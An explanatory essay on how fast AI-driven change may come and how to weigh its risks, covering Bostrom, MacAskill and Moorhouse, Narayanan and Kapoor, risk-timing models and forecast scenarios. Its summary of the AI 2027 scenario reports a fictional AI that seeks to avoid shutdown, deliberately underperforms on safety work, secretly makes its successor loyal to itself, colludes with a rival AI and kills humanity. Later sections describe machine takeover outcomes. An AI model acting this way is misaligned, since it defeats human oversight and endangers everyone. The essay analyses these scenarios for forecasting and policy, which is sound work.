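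Collingridge's dilemma exists at any speed, but speed can make it worse. Suppose a product's harm takes five years of use to appear, and customers take fifteen years to become dependent on the product. Regulators then have ten years in which they know about the harm and can still act easily. If customers become dependent in eighteen months instead, and the harm is a slow disease that still takes five years to appear, regulators never get such a period. This is a good reason to fear people coming to rely on a technology quickly, but that may have little to do with how quickly it is invented. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes show up soon and are easy to correct.

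### Bostrom's urn

Some mistakes would be impossible to correct. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributed largely to luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants. If millions of people could have made them at home from glass, metal and a battery, a few would have, and cities would probably not have survived.

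Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and at least some people have destructive motives. Leaving it might take far more intrusive policing and much stronger global government, and Bostrom acknowledged that both could produce a tyranny.

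The urn analogy does not show that speed itself is dangerous. If each ball has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, a hundred draws carry a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster whether they take a decade or a century. Speed matters if people use the time between draws to prepare. The order of the draws can also matter, since a method for making vaccines within days is much more useful if it arrives before somebody engineers a virus than afterwards.

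### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people may soon have very little time between one new technology and the next. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the number of AI systems at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold. When they wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a given amount of it could do about ten times as much work as a year earlier. If such systems ever did as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort would then grow far faster than it ever has.

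"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would need about a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. Its model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. A rough check gives a similar figure. A century of growth at 4 per cent a year multiplies research effort by about fifty, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as many researchers again, which makes roughly 500-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

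Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here, because extra thinking may not make up for a shortage of experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if medicine did not advance at all. They also expect AI to design much better experiments. The first reply supports their forecast but makes it less worrying, because a century's worth of new mathematics would strain governments less than a century's worth of new weapons. Computational biology is more worrying than mathematics, since it could help somebody design a pathogen.

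If everything sped up equally, they point out, history would take the same course, only faster. The danger comes from the things that do not speed up, such as human thought, conversation and parliamentary timetables. To illustrate, they compress the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had only twenty-four hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. People would have equally little time to think if technology kept its historical pace but everybody were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

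MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a decade would bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, about new weapons, the concentration of power and the rights of digital beings, too fast for the usual trial and error. AI advisers might help with some of these decisions, but others would come before the advisers were good enough to trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that such a decade would be worse than a slow century.

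### Why inventions may spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades even if research speeds up enormously. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four stages: researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and society reorganises itself around them. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate these stages in turn with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps for themselves, and software that fits each user closely.

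The stages follow one another, so the slowest largely determines how long the whole process takes. If invention takes one year, product development two, adoption five and reorganisation twenty, the total is twenty-eight years, and making invention instantaneous would reduce it only to twenty-seven.

The essay's best historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists found little sign of it in the productivity figures. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

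Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to reoffend or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple methods that were decades old. They also describe a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to spot the infection. Errors like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such programs slowly. Safety also limits how fast developers can work. The AlphaZero program taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because it was too dangerous to let them learn by crashing.

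These examples make a strong case that AI's benefits will arrive gradually, but a weaker one that its dangers will. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks, like benefits, come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. But a use can be dangerous without being widespread. A bank cannot replace its clerks with software it hasn't adopted, whereas one laboratory could release an engineered virus while every hospital in the country was still using old software. The four stages protect people much better from harms that require wide adoption than from harms that a single user can cause. Bostrom's black balls can cause the second kind, so fast research could still endanger a society that changes slowly.

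The same point explains why MacAskill and Moorhouse can call progress an average while Narayanan and Kapoor look to the slowest stage. Fields of research run side by side, so a fast one can make up for a slow one, but the steps between a discovery and its everyday use mostly come one after another. A decade could easily produce a century's worth of discoveries while ordinary life changes only as much as it normally would in ten years.

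The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects both the prediction of slow adoption and the idea of strict speed limits on progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, argues that the essay does not acknowledge how great the changes from superintelligent AI may be. Even if those changes came slowly, electrification might be a poor guide to what people would have to adapt to.

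In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although they expect obstacles outside the systems to limit its effects even then. They also concede that AI feels faster than earlier technologies for a good reason. People who heard about the internet in the 1990s often waited years before they could afford a computer and a connection, and learned about it in the meantime. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. This is close to what Toffler meant by future shock, since people can face too many decisions even while their habits and workplaces change slowly.

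### Danger per year and danger per change

Those who favour speed argue that waiting is dangerous too. *State risk* is the danger of remaining in some condition, such as keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch, and it builds up every year. *Transition risk* is the danger of making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligent machine. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "step risk", and the term "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

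Suppose that two paths lead to the same safe future. The slow one takes 100 years, with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each, and the fast one takes 10 years at 0.5 per cent. The total risks are

slow: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 per cent

fast: 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9 per cent

The fast path is safer overall, although each of its years is five times as dangerous. Suppose that it also carries a one-off transition risk *r*, because engineers have less time to test the machine that ends the danger. The chance of getting through safely falls to 0.951 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is about 4.9 per cent, this equals the slow path's 0.905 and going fast has no advantage.

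The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that speeding up tenfold makes each year only five times as dangerous. If the danger comes from drawing balls from Bostrom's urn, ten times as many draws a year should mean ten times the danger, or 1 per cent a year. The fast path's total risk is then 9.6 per cent, which gives it no advantage over the slow one. The second assumption is that the destination is safe. If the yearly danger rises only fivefold during the ten fast years but then returns to 0.1 per cent instead of ending, the total risk over the century is 13.1 per cent, which is worse than going slowly.

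### Whether growth can buy safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, offers a reason why a technologically advanced society might become safe. In the paper's model, a society can give up some consumption to make its technology less dangerous. As people grow richer, another holiday or a bigger car means less to them and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe first rises with technology and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that became rich. Faster growth brings the fall sooner. It may raise the risk in the next few years, but it typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

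The argument works well for state risk but assumes much of what Ogburn doubted. In the model, society chooses the best policy and adjusts it as technology advances. If safety laws arrive forty years late, faster growth could raise the risk long before anyone votes for the spending that would lower it. The argument also assumes that money can buy safety. People can buy air filters and vaccines, but a method for controlling a machine more capable than its makers may not be available at any price when they need it.

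In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk growth is worth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for every year that people run it. They can stop at any time, after which both the growth and the risk end. Let *v* be the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption and puts at risk 1 per cent of something worth *v*, so people should stop when

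0.10 = 0.01 × *v*

or when *v* reaches 10. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 at present. It rises as people get richer, but how quickly depends on how soon extra consumption stops adding much to their lives. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, *v* reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, so that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter instead of a half, people should stop after about four and a half years and a risk of about 4 per cent.

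Both assumptions are within the range economists commonly use, but they lead to answers that differ almost tenfold. Higher consumption alone is a poor reason for most people to risk extinction, unless they care a great deal about becoming many times richer. If AI also saves lives, even cautious people should accept much more risk.

### The deaths that delay would not prevent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the lives that superintelligence could save. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He therefore compares developing AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas some critics of AI compare it to Russian roulette.

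In his simplest calculation, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The startling figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit on *x* drops to 33 per cent. The sum also compares launching now with never launching at all, when the practical question is usually whether to wait.

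Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom cites a simple rule from earlier work that waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers take away. Suppose launching today carries a 20 per cent risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year the risk is 18 per cent, so the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, a gain of one part in forty. Somebody who expects to live another forty years has roughly a one in forty chance of dying that year, so they gain nothing by waiting.

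For humanity as a whole, the relevant danger is extinction from some other cause. If that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 29 years, until the launch risk has fallen to just under 1 per cent. With the same machine and the same safety research, this launch date is a generation later than the one that best protects people now alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer, because risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who want to survive should accept larger ones.

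Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people now alive, not those of future generations. His fuller models also include a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after success, and people's reluctance to bet the years they already have. In most of them, the best delay is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and falls slowly. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that an overall verdict would have to weigh other important factors, including the risk of existential catastrophe considered apart from the interests of existing people. For anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the 97 per cent threshold has little bearing on when to launch.

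The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead*. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has a personal interest in the cures Bostrom hopes for, but he thinks the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

### Stopping, steering, hurrying and pausing

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Such extreme precaution makes sense if the risk from the transition to advanced AI is very high, a few more years of research would barely lower it, and the ban works. Bostrom lists ways a pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less scrupulous developers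 or, through an exemption for national security, to armies. If chips and algorithms went on improving during the pause, AI could leap forward when it ended, without giving people a chance to get used to weaker systems first.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather change the order in which technologies are developed. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up those that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people check what they read. He called this "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". The plan works only if people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones in advance and the defences are ready in time. Air filters fit it well, since they stop both natural and engineered germs and are nearly useless as weapons. General-purpose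 AI is a much harder case, because a system that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender.

The case for accelerating everything depends on more assumptions. Present dangers have to be large compared with the danger of the transition, the world has to be safer afterwards, and governments have to spend more on safety as they grow richer. Counting the deaths that superintelligence might prevent makes acceleration look much better, but only if the benefits reach people soon after superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence weakens this argument. If hospitals take twenty years to adopt new treatments, most of the people Bostrom hopes to save by hurrying would die anyway, unless superintelligence also sped up adoption.

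Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can foresee. They cite the trading curbs that regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by increasing inequality. Resilience works for harms that people can recover from, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about decisions that nobody could reverse, and want preparations to begin before research speeds up. They suggest spreading data centres across democratic countries, so that no single group controls the most capable AI, and building AI tools that help governments make decisions.

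In many of the cases he models, Bostrom prefers that developers move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into full use. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use its abilities. If they paused earlier, they would have only weaker predecessors to work on. This approach depends on developers recognising when they have such a system, keeping it contained while they study it, and being able to wait before using it fully.

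*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that forecasts of AI's effects on society rest largely on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run, which expertise in computer science cannot settle. It also notes that people who are convinced a transformation is coming have a strong reason to get there first. A confident forecast of rapid progress can therefore help cause the race it describes. A developer with a three-month lead cannot safely pause for a year unless its rivals do too.

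## The range of futures that scenario writers describe

Flawed training, slow governments and competition between developers would all affect one another, but arguments that consider each one separately don't easily show how. Some forecasters therefore write scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold. If a company in the story pauses to fix a dangerous system, the writer must also decide what its rivals do in the meantime, who finds out, and how long the repair takes. When every answer seems far-fetched, the writer has found a weak point in the argument. But a coherent scenario shows only that events could unfold that way, not how likely they are to do so.

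### Detail and probability

Readers easily mistake a coherent story for a likely one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called one form of this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations, gave a higher probability on average. The two averages cannot both be right, because relations break off in every case where both events happen. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a cause, even though adding another event made the whole story less probable.

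A scenario writer who chooses the most likely event at every step can still produce an unrealistic story. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, the forecaster Eli Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance each month of some extraordinary event. A writer who always picked the most likely outcome for each month would never include one, yet the chance of at least one over five years is about 84 per cent (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). A realistic story therefore needs some events that are individually unlikely, and critics can then attack each of them as implausible.

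### Speed and control

The main scenarios differ in how fast change comes and who is in control at the end. In *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others describe very rapid change with two alternative endings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence little by little, without any attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Wood's *Future Technology*, a report on a debate among futurists, discusses whether people could merge with the machines.

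| | People stay in control | Machines end up in control | People and machines merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a few years | The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, with power in very few hands | The "race" ending of *AI 2027* | Too fast for a merger, according to Wood |
| Gradually, perhaps over decades | AI as a normal technology | Gradual disempowerment | The merger that Kurzweil hopes for |

### A race told month by month

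*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI systems that are good at AI research, because each one helps to build the next. By early 2026 these systems let OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without them. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, which together do the work of 1.5 million of the best human coders. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. The scenario therefore includes the bottlenecks that Thorstad emphasises, but they don't stop the acceleration. By September, 300,000 copies of a better system, Agent-4, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

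Two things make this dangerous. First, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's systems in February 2027, and by the autumn China is only two months behind. Second, OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. The company also rewards honesty, but can check it only on a narrow range of questions. Agent-4 ends up with its own goals, including continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown.

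Researchers then find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety problems, which would be expected if the copies had been deliberately doing that work badly. AI Futures Project describes the evidence as suggestive but inconclusive. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China catches up. The story depends on both a mismatch of pace and a conflict of interests, since the researchers have noticed signs of a conflict but the race leaves them little time to investigate.

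In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. It hides this fairly easily, because the research looks much like the research needed to make Agent-5 loyal to the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. It and its Chinese counterpart each warn their own government about the other side's weapons, and each government gives its own system factories and armies to run. In 2029 the two systems, both misaligned, reach a real compromise and propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

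The authors are much less sure of this last step than the story suggests. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at less than 50 per cent, since it would have to give up very little to keep people alive. He also recalled giving Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Even if everything else in the story were certain, a 15 per cent chance of those goals and a 50 per cent chance of extinction given them would make the combined chance 7.5 per cent. That figure is little guide to whether machines will take control, because they could do so in many other ways. Similarly, a grandmaster will almost certainly beat a beginner, although any particular sequence of forty moves is extremely unlikely.

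In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to stop and investigate. Researchers cut off Agent-4's copies from their shared memory and question them separately, and their answers conflict. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system that has to reason in readable English, so that people can see what it is planning. The new system speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. To make up for lost time, the President forces rival American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. In April 2028 the company builds a superintelligence that appears to follow instructions.

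Those instructions come from a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to democratic institutions or keeps it permanently. Humans and machines avoid a conflict in this ending, but a few humans may still end up in one with everybody else.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. He told AXRP that his team had tried to write an ending that would still turn out well if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable. That failure doesn't rule out such a path, but it shows that the happy ending depends most on solving alignment within those few months. The ending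 should therefore not reassure a reader who expects alignment to take five years.

In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040*, a scenario that they do recommend. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, it calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *AI 2027* had already considered how inspectors might check such a deal, most simply by confirming that chips are switched off. A country could hide some chips, but a secret site with 5 per cent of the old computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. This research would matter little over a few months but much more over many years, so a decade-long slowdown would need better checks than a short pause.

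### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a scenario that correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, sweeping controls on chip exports, and AI systems that reason step by step. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. He also made mistakes. The blog Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* coauthor as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". One successful scenario is limited evidence of skill, since many people were making predictions in 2021 and readers remember the ones that came true.

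*AI 2027* is specific partly so that people can check its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario expected to take 13 months would take 20. If that pace continued, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029 instead of December 2027. The forecast would be substantially wrong, but a government that needs ten years to prepare would still have too little time.

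An average also gives every measure equal weight, although some matter far more to the scenario. One of the most important is how much AI already speeds up AI research, because that determines how strong the feedback is in 2027. AI Futures Project concedes that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. It had not known about a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It says it wishes it had better estimates. Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the scenario's forecast, as one of the graders noted in a comment on Second Thoughts. Revenue shows that customers want the product, and it pays for more computing power, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up AI research.

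The authors' forecasts moved later and then earlier again. When they published, their *mode*, the single most likely year for AGI, was 2027. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Medians tend to be later than modes in such forecasts because progress might stall for decades. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and later moved to about 2030, though he still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at around 20 per cent.

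In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's next update shortened its forecasts slightly further. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a median that moves by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the exact date.

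The most detailed published criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger who uses the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It concerns the forecast that supported the date, which extended a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. One of the curves in that forecast assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later ones together with it take

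*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

With *T* at 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI can start with one-minute or one-hour tasks. AI's present abilities therefore have little effect on the date. titotal also argued that the curve came with little justification and fitted past data poorly.

An infinite task length can make sense, because a system that could finish anything a person could, however long it took, would have no upper limit on this measure. The weak point is the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the reduction were only 5 per cent, the curve would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45, and the two rates are hard to tell apart with a few years of data. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that changing this number can affect the forecast a great deal.

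The *AI 2027* team accepted some of titotal's points and changed its model. In July 2025 it added a note to the scenario saying that updates had pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, and in December it corrected an incorrectly generated graph. Lifland still rejects titotal's view that such exercises have little value. He also explained that the story came before much of the modelling. Rewriting it around a different year would have taken a lot of work, so the team mostly used the forecasts to explain its reasoning. The errors therefore do little damage to the story's chain of events, but the model also gave the date much less independent support than a reader of the appendices might have supposed.

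### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario that doesn't depend on machines deceiving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, who also bought most of what they produced. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Cultures needed people as writers, artists and audiences. Votes and laws mattered too, but governments also had reason to respect them because they depended on people's cooperation.

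If AI became cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. As wages shrank, people would have less money to spend and so less influence over what firms produce. The government would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and pay more attention to them than to its citizens, and AI systems would do the work of officials and police who might once have refused an order. People would also get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI, which would affect what they thought of these changes. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and so in an existential catastrophe.

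People support others who contribute little to the economy. Pensioners live comfortably in many countries because they can vote and because working people care about them and expect to grow old themselves. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Many are autocracies, but Norway is a rich democracy with a generous welfare state. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights and their share of the income before employers and governments stop needing them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian teachers, police and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed none of its people.

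Narayanan and Kapoor think people will stay in control and a growing share of jobs will consist of directing and checking AI. The two scenarios could look identical for years. They diverge when a firm can make more money by removing its human supervisors than by keeping them. Competition protects those jobs if supervised systems make fewer costly mistakes, but removes them if supervisors mainly cause delays, unless the law requires firms to keep them.

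### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil's merger of people and machines would extend a trend that already includes spectacles, pacemakers and cochlear implants. Wood argues that the merger works only if AI improves slowly enough for people to remain in charge while they adapt. He cites Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who compared a sudden leap in AI to an express train and asked whether anyone could hitch a lift by sticking out a thumb.

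Tallinn gave three reasons to expect a sudden leap. First, a leap requires only that computers at some point become better than people at writing software, not that exponential progress continue indefinitely. Second, the right algorithm might arrive without warning, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did in 1993. Third, computers keep getting faster while researchers look for that algorithm, so the first superhuman AI might start on hardware several orders of magnitude faster than it needs.

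Wiles's proof surprised other mathematicians, but he had worked on it for seven years, so the example is better evidence that progress can be hidden than that it can be instantaneous. Tallinn expected spare computing power to make one machine extremely fast. Leading developers now train their systems on about as much computing power as they can afford, which leaves little to spare during training. But running a finished system takes far less, so the spare capacity could instead provide an enormous workforce. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its superhuman programmer on 6 per cent of its computing power.

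Wood also warns that expert calculations can be wrong, citing a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. Scientists expected a yield of 4 to 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that the most common form of lithium in it would not react. Fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of them died. The case is a good reason to leave a wide margin for error, but not to expect a sudden leap in AI, since an unknown reaction could also have made the bomb weaker. Wood considers the outcome "still wide open".

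### Twelve possible endings

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), was more interested in where people might end up than in how they would get there. He described twelve outcomes, which range from flourishing to extinction:

- In a *libertarian utopia*, humans, machines and mixtures of the two live side by side and respect one another's property. In an *egalitarian utopia*, they abolish property and guarantee everyone an income.
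- A superintelligence may rule openly and well as a *benevolent dictator*, help people from behind the scenes as a *protector god*, or act only as a *gatekeeper* that prevents anyone from building another superintelligence.
- People may confine a superintelligence and use it as an *enslaved god*.
- People may prevent superintelligence altogether, through a surveillance state (*1984*) or by returning to a simpler way of life (*reversion*).
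- A superintelligence may keep some people as a *zookeeper* keeps animals.
- Machines may replace humanity as its *descendants*, with people's blessing, or as its *conquerors*, without it.
- Humanity may bring about its own *self-destruction* by other means before it builds a superintelligence.

Tegmark's twelve scenarios differ in how well people live as well as in who has control. Under the benevolent dictator, people have lost control to an AI, yet they might live much better than they would under the human rulers of *1984*. Tegmark gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and they are not necessarily equally likely.

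Some outcomes also need an explanation of why they would last. In the libertarian utopia, for example, machines far more capable than people would have to leave human property alone. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that machines might respect human property out of self-interest. If they robbed people for being obsolete, better machines could later rob them for the same reason. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so at some point a machine would have no successor to fear. The second-best machine could foresee that, and would have less reason to respect property rights that were going to fail anyway. Assadi's argument is most convincing if nobody knows when progress will end.

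### How institutions describe the range

Official reports give far less detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts, says that progress up to 2030 could slow down or level off, for instance because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at about its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This range almost certainly includes the truth, but it is too wide to give a minister much help in choosing what to prepare for first. *AI 2027* tells a minister exactly what to prepare for, but it is almost certainly wrong in its particulars.

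In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could likewise decide in advance which events would make them act on AI. Suggested triggers include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The review also recommends conditional forecasts, because officials learn little from a 20 per cent chance of some event unless they also know how a treaty or an investment would change it.

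The review found that the methods behind the forecasts are immature. Leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often become useless within two years because systems reach the top scores. Few outsiders have checked the most influential forecasting models, and forecasters can't continuously track what the newest systems can do. Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently, but even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

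The review has limitations of its own. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers had to correct invented citations and overconfident claims, though they checked every reference. They did not search the literature systematically. They largely assumed that investment and improvement would continue, and did not work out what would happen if AI stagnated for a long time, although progress has faltered before, in the "AI winters". A planner who used only the review's scenarios would be less prepared if smarter-than-human machines never arrived than if they arrived early.

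The most serious gap is that hardly any AGI forecasts have reached the date when they can be scored. Sarma and colleagues therefore cannot say which method deserves the most trust, and they suggest forecasting smaller milestones that can be checked sooner. *AI 2027* is an early example of a forecast that has been graded, but the grading covers only one year, for which it predicted mostly ordinary progress. *AI 2027* had warned that its forecasts through the end of 2026 were much better grounded than its later ones, because AI's own contribution to research begins to dominate the scenario from 2027.

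## What earlier periods of rapid change and earlier predictions show

People have long predicted disaster from new technology and the arrival of thinking machines. Forecasts made decades ago are easier to score because many of their dates have passed.

### Whether future shock arrived

Toffler expected millions of people in the richest countries to break down by 2000. In American household surveys, about 29 per cent of adults under 55 had a mental disorder in a given year in the early 1990s, and about 31 per cent a decade later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share receiving treatment rose from 12 to 20 per cent, which may have made mental illness seem to be spreading. For England, *Revisiting the one in four* reports that the overall rate of psychiatric disorder hardly changed between 2000 and 2014. Psychosis rose from about half of 1 per cent to more than 1 per cent,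 but the surveys' definition included people on antipsychotic drugs, so increased prescribing may explain the rise.

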